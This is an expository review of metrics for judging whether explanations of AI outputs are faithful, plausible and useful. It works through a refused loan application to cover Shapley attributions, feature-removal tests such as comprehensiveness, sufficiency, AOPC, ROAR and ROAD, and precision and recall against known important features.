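# Metrics for the quality and faithfulness of explanations of AI outputs

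## Explanations, and what it means for one to be faithful

An explanation of an AI output is an account of why a model produced that output for a particular input. It may list the features of the input that mattered, describe a change that would have reversed the result, or set out the reasoning that led to it. Explanations matter most when an output affects somebody's life, such as when a bank refuses a loan or a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can follow a neural network of millions or billions of parameters line by line, as they could a short decision tree, so researchers have built many methods that produce explanations after the fact. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output, and an explanation can look reasonable but be wrong about the model. Metrics for explanations are meant to quantify how good an explanation is, and much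 of the difficulty is deciding what "good" should mean.

### One refused application

A lender's credit model is a function that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_K)$, such as the length of someone's credit history, and returns a score $f(x)$, which the lender compares with a threshold. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo simulated records for 50,000 credit customers, with ten features each, and trained a neural network to predict the probability that a customer defaults within 18 months. In their example, the lender approves applicants who score at or below 0.25 and declines the rest. One applicant scores 0.294, so the lender declines them. This applicant has no overdue accounts, but has a shorter credit history than average and three credit inquiries in the past twelve months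 (an inquiry is a lender's request for someone's credit file).

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision switches, which here means the inputs where the score crosses 0.25. With only two features, it would be a line on a chart with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.

The lender could explain the refusal in several ways. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its influence on the score; for this applicant, about 60% goes to credit history and 31% to the recent inquiries. A *rationale* identifies a set of features as important, such as credit history and inquiries, without giving numbers. A *local surrogate* is a simple model, often a weighted sum of the features, that approximates the complex one for inputs close to this applicant's. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a changed input for which the model would have decided differently,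 such as the same application with fewer inquiries.

*Written reasons* are explanations in sentences. A program can produce them by turning an attribution into prose, as *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates with a refused loan. A language model can also produce both the score and the reasons. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, prompted models for a repayment probability and a brief explanation of it, and treated the explanation as an unverified claim.

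### Where the 60% comes from

An attribution of this kind needs a *reference input* to compare the applicant with. The reference supplies the values that replace features when a method "removes" them. Nair and colleagues used an imaginary applicant at the 75th percentile of every feature, with a default probability of 0.016. They worked in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where the reference scores −4.117 and the refused applicant −0.876. The attribution has to divide the gap of 3.241 among the ten features.

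Swapping in the applicant's values one feature at a time does not settle the division, because the effect of a swap can depend on which swaps came before it. Take an invented case with two features. The score is 0 at the reference, 1 with only the first feature swapped in, 0.5 with only the second, and 3 with both. The first feature adds 1 if it goes first and 2.5 if it goes second. Its *Shapley value* is the average over the two orders, 1.75. The second feature gets 1.25, and the two add up to 3. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how players in a cooperative game should share the winnings. For $K$ features the formula is

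$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $k$. Ten features require $2^{10}$, or 1,024, evaluations of the model. For the refused applicant they give:

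| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.928 | 59.5% |
| Credit inquiries, past 12 months | 1.010 | 31.2% |
| Card inquiries, past 24 months | 0.186 | 5.7% |
| Average card balance | 0.112 | 3.5% |
| The other six features together | 0.005 | 0.2% |

The best-known variant is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP fills in an absent feature with an average over the data instead of the value from one reference applicant. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of filling in absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the model's output.

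That proof doesn't determine which reference to use, and the choice matters a great deal. Any feature on which the applicant and the reference agree gets zero, which is why the overdue accounts contribute nothing above. If the reference were instead someone with the same short credit history and no inquiries, that person's default probability would be around 0.11 on the table's figures, comfortably an approval. Credit history's share would then fall from 60% to zero, although the model has not changed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants who narrowly passed as references, usually 50 for each refusal, and tries two ways of picking them. The paper notes that neither way follows from the Shapley rule.

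A feature with a large attribution also need not be part of the smallest change that would lead to approval. In log-odds the threshold of 0.25 is −1.099, so the refused applicant missed it by only 0.22. The applicant's three inquiries contributed 1.010, and Nair and colleagues found the model's response to inquiries mostly linear, so each inquiry adds roughly 0.34. With two inquiries instead of three, the probability would have been about 0.23, and the lender would have approved the card. Credit history therefore has the largest attribution but is not part of the counterfactual, and both explanations are true of the model.

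### True, convincing, useful

An applicant who gets one of these explanations might want to know whether it is true of the model, which is a separate question from whether it sounds convincing or is helpful.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility. *Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did for a given input. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because an odd-looking one would at least make the judge suspicious.

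An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an extreme example of each. A printout of every weight in the model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If a researcher asked people how they would decide the case themselves, then presented their answer to them as the model's reasoning, they would find it very convincing, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

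If the bank's letter gave high card balances as the reason for the refusal, the explanation would be plausible, since lenders do worry about debt. But it would be false, because balances account for about 4% of the gap in this model.

Something similar happens with real language models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. The researchers also asked each model whether a given feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the answer with the direction of the feature's SHAP values. One model answered "positive" for the feature that mattered most to its bankruptcy predictions, but the measured effect was strongly negative. When the prompt also asked for a short justification, answers matched the measurements for between 29% and 57% of features, depending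 on the model; guessing would match 33%. The researchers suspect that the answers follow words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than the computation.

This is decent evidence that fluent reasons can be false, but it has limits. The models were small, at 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the SHAP values were estimated from only four random orderings per case. The question was also about a feature's impact in general, which is not quite the same as explaining one decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that explain a separate credit model. Their feature rankings generally matched the credit model's ranking poorly unless the prompt included it.

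*Usefulness*, or whether someone can act on the explanation, is another separate property. Length of credit history may have the largest attribution, but the applicant can only wait for it to grow. They have more control over the number of credit inquiries.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example in which a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and they perform better. The highlights are a useful signal of whether the model is right, but they don't explain its answers, because the highlighted words played no special part in them.

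### Precision and recall

An explanation can be unfaithful by naming features that did not matter or by leaving out features that did. Suppose four features caused a model's refusal, and an explanation names two of them plus one that did not matter. Its *precision* is the fraction of the features it names that mattered, 2/3. Its *recall* is the fraction of the four features that it names, 2/4.

Whether it is worse for an explanation to name a wrong feature or miss a real one depends on the reader. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs high precision, because acting on a wrongly named feature wastes effort. Recall matters more to the scientist, who can weed out a few false leads and would much rather do that than miss a real one.

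Confusingly, the same two words have a standard use for scoring a model's predictions. Say a lender runs its model over 1,000 old loans, 100 of which defaulted. The model flags 80 loans, and 50 of those did default. Its precision is 50/80, or 62.5%, and its recall is 50/100. These figures compare the model with the world, over many cases. The figures in the previous example compare an explanation with the model, for a single case. Neither pair constrains the other: a model that is often wrong can come with a perfectly faithful explanation of each mistake. Papers on explanation often report both kinds, so a "precision of 0.8" means little until one knows what the authors were counting. (With explanations in the form of rules there is a further sense, the share of the cases a rule covers in which the model gives the stated output.)

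### Testing without an answer key

The count of two out of three depends on knowing which four features mattered. For a real neural network, usually nobody knows this. Its owner can inspect every parameter and run it on any input, but the parameters don't directly show why the network produced a given output.

People cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by judging it directly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong, they would not need the explanation. Having experts mark the "correct" reasons in advance also fails, because the marks record how a person would decide, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with an explanation that puts the weight on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome".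 Examining the explanation more closely cannot show whether it is false or the model really does rely on those words through some accident of its training data.

So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what should happen if an explanation is faithful and checking whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a surrogate, should therefore reproduce the model's decisions.
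- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two near-identical applicants with near-identical scores should then get similar explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the supposedly important parts should then change the output, and erasing the rest should not.

All three assumptions are shaky. Lyu and colleagues challenge the first with the example of sorting algorithms, which produce identical output by quite different procedures. The third fails in the two-feature example above, where the first feature was worth 1 or 2.5 depending on the second. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them. Lyu and colleagues add that checks of this sort are at best necessary conditions for faithfulness. Failing one counts against an explanation. Each pass gives some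 reason for confidence, but an explanation that passes every check may still be unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than with a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so anyone who looks for an input where the two diverge will find one. They would ask how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the use at hand.

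Many people have tried to supply such numbers. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that propose a metric or a variant of one, excluding tests that need human subjects. Their last database search was in January 2025. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 aim directly at faithfulness and 12 at plausibility. The literature directly supports 25 of the groups for feature attributions, but only two for explanations in natural language, the form an applicant is most likely to read. Different metrics often give inconsistent results, and few come with a threshold for a good score. When there is no threshold, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation at least scores better than a random one.

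## Removing features to test importance scores

If a feature mattered to a decision, removing it should change the model's score. Most tests of feature attributions and rationales measure this change in much the same way. The tester ranks the features by the importance the explanation assigns them, removes either the top ones or everything else, and reruns the model. They then compare the change in score with what the explanation implies. The test is probably popular largely because it doesn't require a known correct explanation, only a model that the tester can query again.

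Researchers rely on these tests when they propose new explanation methods. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) ranked features by how much their values differ between altered inputs that flip a model's decision and those that don't. They called the resulting explanations more faithful than those of established methods because the explanations did better on two removal scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on two medical datasets. That conclusion holds only if the two scores measure faithfulness.

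### One late payment, recorded twice

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text classifiers in 2020. Both metrics apply to a rationale $R$. To score an attribution, the tester uses the $k$ features with the highest values as $R$.

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the decision it made, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the named features, and $x_R$ is the input with only those features. High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important features should lower the score, and low sufficiency is good because those features alone should be enough to keep it high.

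Take an invented applicant whose file holds the same late payment twice, as entries A and B, and also shows high card use, C. The lender's model gives these refusal scores, depending on which of the three are in the file:

| Entries present | A, B and C | A and C, or B and C | A and B | A or B alone | C alone | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

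The rationale {A} has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The rationale {C} has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. So {C} is better by comprehensiveness and {A} by sufficiency.

The duplicate record causes the reversal. When the tester removes A, the late payment is still there as B, so the score barely moves and A looks unimportant. When the tester keeps only A, losing B does not lower the score, because A carries the same information, and A looks powerful. Card use has no duplicate, so removing it lowers the score by the full 0.30, but on its own it raises the score only from 0.10 to 0.20.

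Both numbers are correct. If the applicant got only entry A deleted, the score would fall by just 0.05, and A by itself brings the score to 0.60. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a rationale can be read as a claim that the decision depended on the named features or as a claim that those features are enough to support it. When the file contains a duplicate of A, A can be enough to support the decision even though the decision hardly depends on it.

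The problem remains with longer rationales. Among pairs, {A, B} has the best comprehensiveness, 0.70, with a sufficiency of 0.30. The pair {A, C} has the best sufficiency, 0.05, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.30. If a refusal letter gave the two reasons with the best comprehensiveness, it would list the same late payment twice.

### Scoring a whole ranking

Comprehensiveness needs a cut-off between important and unimportant features, and the result can depend on which cut-off is chosen. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of a text's tokens to the top 50%. Other metrics track the model's score as features are removed in ranked order until none remain.

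A *deletion curve* plots the score as the tester removes features from the most important to the least. An *insertion curve* starts from an input with everything removed and restores features in the same order. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features out of $K$, the area under the deletion curve is

$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x_{\setminus S_{k-1}}) + f(x_{\setminus S_k})}{2}$$

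and the insertion area is the same sum with $x_{S_k}$ in place of $x_{\setminus S_k}$. A good ranking makes the score fall early under deletion (small area) and rise early under insertion (large area).

The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, averages the drops over the first $L$ removals, and higher is better:

$$\text{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

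Samek and colleagues devised it for image classifiers, where they replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. For the applicant with the duplicate record, the three possible kinds of ranking come out as follows (A and B are interchangeable):

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | AOPC, all three removals (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
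| A, B, C | 0.517 | 0.567 | 0.388 |
| A, C, B | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.288 |
| C, A, B | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.350 |

The ranking A, C, B is the best of the three by insertion and the worst by deletion. Under insertion, B adds nothing once A has been added, so C should come next. Under deletion, the score stays high until A and B, the two copies of the late payment, are both removed, so B should come right after A. Stopping AOPC early also changes which ranking scores best. After one removal, the ranking that starts with C scores 0.150 and the two that start with A score 0.025.

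### Checking the numbers, not just the order

An attribution gives amounts as well as an order, and two further metrics test the amounts. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attribution as a forecast. The tester perturbs the input by some random amount $I$, adds up the attributions $\phi$ for the features that changed, weighted by how much each changed, and compares that sum with the actual change in the score:

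$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better, and a perfect forecast gives zero. *Faithfulness correlation* is more lenient. The tester removes random sets $S$ of $n$ features and checks only whether larger sums of attributions go with larger drops:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation}(\phi) = \operatorname{corr}_{S:\,|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

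Both depend on how many features the tester removes at once. For the same applicant, the Shapley values are 0.292 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.217 for C, which add up to the gap of 0.80 between the full file and the empty one. Another attribution could assign each feature the drop from removing it alone, which is 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.30 for C. To score both attributions, the tester codes each entry as 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, so that $I$ marks the removed entries.

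| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one at a time | Infidelity, removing two at a time | Correlation, one at a time | Correlation, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.041 | 0.033 | −1 | +1 |
| Single-feature drops | 0 | 0.122 | +1 | −1 |

When the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values look as wrong as they could be, because they rank the late payment above card use and the removals give the opposite order. When the tester removes two at a time, the Shapley values look right, because the tester sometimes removes both copies together and the score falls by 0.70. The correlations exaggerate this change, since two of the three features are identical and the correlation can only be −1 or +1, but the swing in infidelity does not come from this restriction.

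The rival method gets zero infidelity by construction. For any fixed way of perturbing the input, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is the solution of a least-squares problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the formula, which is due to Yeh and colleagues. When features are removed one at a time, the solution is the list of drops that the removals cause, which is what the rival method measures. In a four-feature model from Shanklin and colleagues, the attribution with zero infidelity has the worst comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency of the three that they compare.

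A similar overlap affects a recent benchmark on tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets. Their two faithfulness metrics both alter features and check how the prediction changes; one replaces features with a baseline value one by one, in order of importance. Feature Ablation, one of the three methods, works in a similar way. It explains a prediction by removing or replacing individual features and measuring how much the output changes, so a good score for it would partly reflect its similarity to the metrics. The researchers' main finding does not depend on this overlap. Explanation quality did not always go along with how well the model predicted, and it seemed to vary mostly with the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features,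 so a score from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2022, avoids outright removal for numerical features and adds random noise instead. Its *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average size of the change when the noise affects only the top $k$ features. Its *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the same quantity when the noise affects only the others:

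$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big],\; x' = x \text{ with noise on } S_k \qquad \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x'')|\,\big],\; x'' = x \text{ with noise on the rest}$$

High PGI and low PGU are good, and the benchmark reports the area under each as $k$ varies. PGI uses the absolute change in the prediction, whereas comprehensiveness rewards only drops. Suppose a long employment record counts in a refused applicant's favour, so that removing it raises the refusal score. An explanation that names the record then has lower comprehensiveness but higher PGI. Which metric is appropriate depends on whether the explanation should list only the reasons for the refusal or everything that influenced the decision.

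### What takes the place of a removed feature

Like a Shapley value, a removal test needs a reference input. Testers can delete words from text, but in images and tables they have to fill the gap, usually with black pixels, a blurred copy or an average over the data. Even the standard deletion and insertion tests for images use different references. Shanklin and colleagues describe deletion as setting pixels to zero and insertion as starting from a blurred copy of the image.

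The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. The scores in the example assume that "removing" high card use means replacing it with low card use, which gives 0.60 for the file with A and B. Suppose the tester instead uses the average card use of all applicants, which is also fairly high, and the model then gives 0.87 for the file with both A and B, and 0.83 for the file with only one of them. The comprehensiveness of {C} falls from 0.30 to 0.03, below the 0.05 of {A}. The sufficiency of {A} improves from 0.30 to 0.07, because the file that keeps only A now has average card use. Although the applicant and the model are the same as before, {A} now scores better than {C} on both metrics, which ranked the two differently when the replacement was low card use.

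The attributions themselves also depend on the reference, as with the refused applicant's credit history. Sarpong and Commey cite work on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference to the input. For the same model and input, changing the reference from zeros to averages can reverse the sign of most features' attributions. They don't regard this as a failure, since each reference corresponds to a different question, but readers can't interpret the attributions if a paper doesn't state its reference. For a credit refusal, the law and the purpose of the notice give some grounds for choosing one reference over another.

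### Inputs that the model never met

The main objection to removal tests is that they measure the model's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is one example. If the model's score drops sharply, the removed pixels may have been important, or the model may just handle grey patches badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower accuracy. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, which classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held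 most of the information needed to classify the images. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, but in a removal test it would have counted as evidence that the randomly chosen pixels mattered.

Tabular data has the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the example, entries A and B record the same payment, so real files contain both or neither. The score of 0.85, which made {A} look unimportant, comes from a file with only one of them, and the model never saw such a file in training.

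One reply is to allow only realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that this is usually done by filling a removed feature with values that are plausible given the remaining features. In the example, B is still in the file, so the only plausible value for A is "late". A is therefore filled with its original value, and its comprehensiveness is 0. If the tester treats the two entries as one feature and removes both, comprehensiveness is 0.70. Both procedures use only realistic files, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the late payment. This is one reason why Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies includes stating what counts as a feature and how the study groups features. They add that realistic filling usually requires a second model, which also needs checking.

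### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different reply, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets, then replaces the top 10% in each image with the average colour. The tester trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, records its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The new network has seen altered images throughout its training, so if its accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have carried information that the rest did not.

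The experiment tested 18 ways of estimating importance on three image collections, with five networks trained for every setting. It used two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and a simple edge detector. The three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than the random ranking. Only some techniques that combine many noisy estimates, such as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat it. These results are for image classifiers and methods from 2018, and they don't carry over directly to the models or attributions of 2026. The comparison with a random ranking remains useful because it gives a reference point for scores that otherwise have no threshold.

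Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that, after retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one that made the decision. They argued that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. If the lender's model used only entry A and ignored B, an explanation that named A would be perfectly faithful. But if a tester applied ROAR by deleting A from every file and retraining, the new model would learn from B instead, accuracy would stay the same, and the explanation would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues noted that removing redundant features may cause no drop until all of them are gone, and they advised testers to mask any inputs that a model is known to ignore before retraining it.

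Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They generated records with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features, and began removing the informative ones. They took this as a success for ROAR.

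ROAR's value as a test of faithfulness is less clear. In the formula for the data, all 16 features share a common source of noise that is much larger than the signal. A linear model fitted to such data will generally put weight on the 12 uninformative features, because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. So the original model did rely on them, which is why its accuracy fell when they were removed. ROAR correctly identified these features as uninformative, but wrongly suggested that the model didn't use them. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the distinction in general terms, saying that AOPC measures the particular model, while ROAR is more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. ROAR also grades a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single refusal is faithful.

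### Clues in the gaps

The retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyzed the consequences in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The retrained network can then classify each picture by the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution receives a poor score.

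They expressed the problem in terms of mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered picture. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{what the test measures}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{information in the remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{information in the mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

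The tester wants to measure only the information in the remaining pixels. If the removed pixels all have one colour that appears nowhere else, the mask is visible in the picture, so the correction is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class leaks into the result. The correction roughly cancels this leak when the mask is hard to recover from the picture.

Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore fills the gaps with estimated values plus some noise to make them hard to spot. Rong and colleagues report that the grades then depend much less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first, an arbitrary choice that had been producing contradictory rankings of methods. They also found that skipping the retraining changes the results little and reduces computation by up to 99%. It also means that the test uses the original model instead of a retrained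 one.

ROAR and ROAD results both depend partly on how blurry an attribution map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on small images in which accuracy did not fall for three methods, including Integrated Gradients, until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was responsible, and when they blurred their own maps, the difference largely disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. Redundancy is a likely cause. Removing the pixels ranked highest by a scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels that contain much of the same information, while removing those ranked highest by a blurry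 map deletes the whole patch.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) tries to get the benefit of retraining without the leak. It fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked, so the model gets used to gaps whose positions don't depend on any explanation, and it keeps the removals in the test similar to those in training. The paper's way of checking the metric is perhaps more useful than the metric itself. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method's output. More noise should make an explanation less faithful, so they knew the correct order of the versions in advance and could check which metrics recovered it. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity did so more reliably than existing metrics. The experiment shows that F-Fidelity detects random noise, but it doesn't test whether the metric detects systematic errors, such as always naming the features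 that a loan officer would expect.

### How much text each method keeps

Testing attributions for language models raises the same difficulties, plus one that concerns the attributions' scale. Deleting words produces broken sentences, so Zhao and Shan proposed gentler versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2024, called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. They treat each word's attribution $s_i$, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. If a word is not kept, the tester sets its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to zero. The tester then measures the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be that distance when important words tend to be kept, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when important words tend to be dropped, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when all embeddings are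 zero.

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher scores are better on both metrics. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can raise its score just by assigning larger attributions. If the attributions average 0.5, about half the text is kept, and if they average 0.1, about a tenth is. Half the text naturally gives an output closer to the original than a tenth of it does.

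The effect was large in Huang and Chan's test on film reviews, which used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model. Six established attribution methods kept between 8 and 21 words per review on average and scored between 0.032 and 0.089 on Soft-NS. With random numbers as importance scores, 80 words were kept and the Soft-NS score was 0.132, higher than for all six methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

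Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's attributions to a power $\alpha$, and picks $\alpha$ so that their average equals $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Take four words with attributions 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.40. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, an average of 0.22, and leaves their order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

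Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on five datasets, with the Llama model and a Mistral model of similar size. On sufficiency, random numbers now had the lowest average on both models, as they should. No method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, random numbers still had a higher average than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random only at settings of $\pi$ above about 0.5. Huang and Chan say they can't tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

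The correction equalises the amount of text but doesn't answer the objection about strange inputs, because a sentence with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything people write. One set of results seems to reflect this problem. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the corrected comprehensiveness scores for one of the models run from about 1.6 to 2.4. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. These large values also dominate that model's averages. Grad-ELLM ranks first with an average of 0.92, but over the other four datasets it averages 0.55, slightly behind two older methods at 0.57.

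## Precision and recall against a known answer

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which features mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a case in which they know the important features in advance, then counting how many of them appear in the explanation.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a model has 20 input features and uses 4 of them. An explanation names 5 features, and 3 of those are right. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two, and stays closer to the lower one:

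$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} = 0.67$$

Five features picked at random would average 0.20 precision and 0.25 recall, so this explanation does much better than chance.

An attribution ranks all 20 features, so the tester has to decide how many of them count as named. Say the four features that the model uses come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th in the ranking:

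| Features named | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Naming more features never lowers recall, and naming all 20 makes it perfect however bad the ranking is. Many benchmarks therefore name exactly as many features as the model uses, which makes precision and recall equal (0.75 here). Others avoid the cut-off and measure how much of the total attribution goes to the set $T$ of features that the model uses:

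$$\text{share}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\phi_i|}$$

This also needs a comparison with chance. If $T$ covers 40% of an image, a random attribution will put about 40% of its total in $T$.

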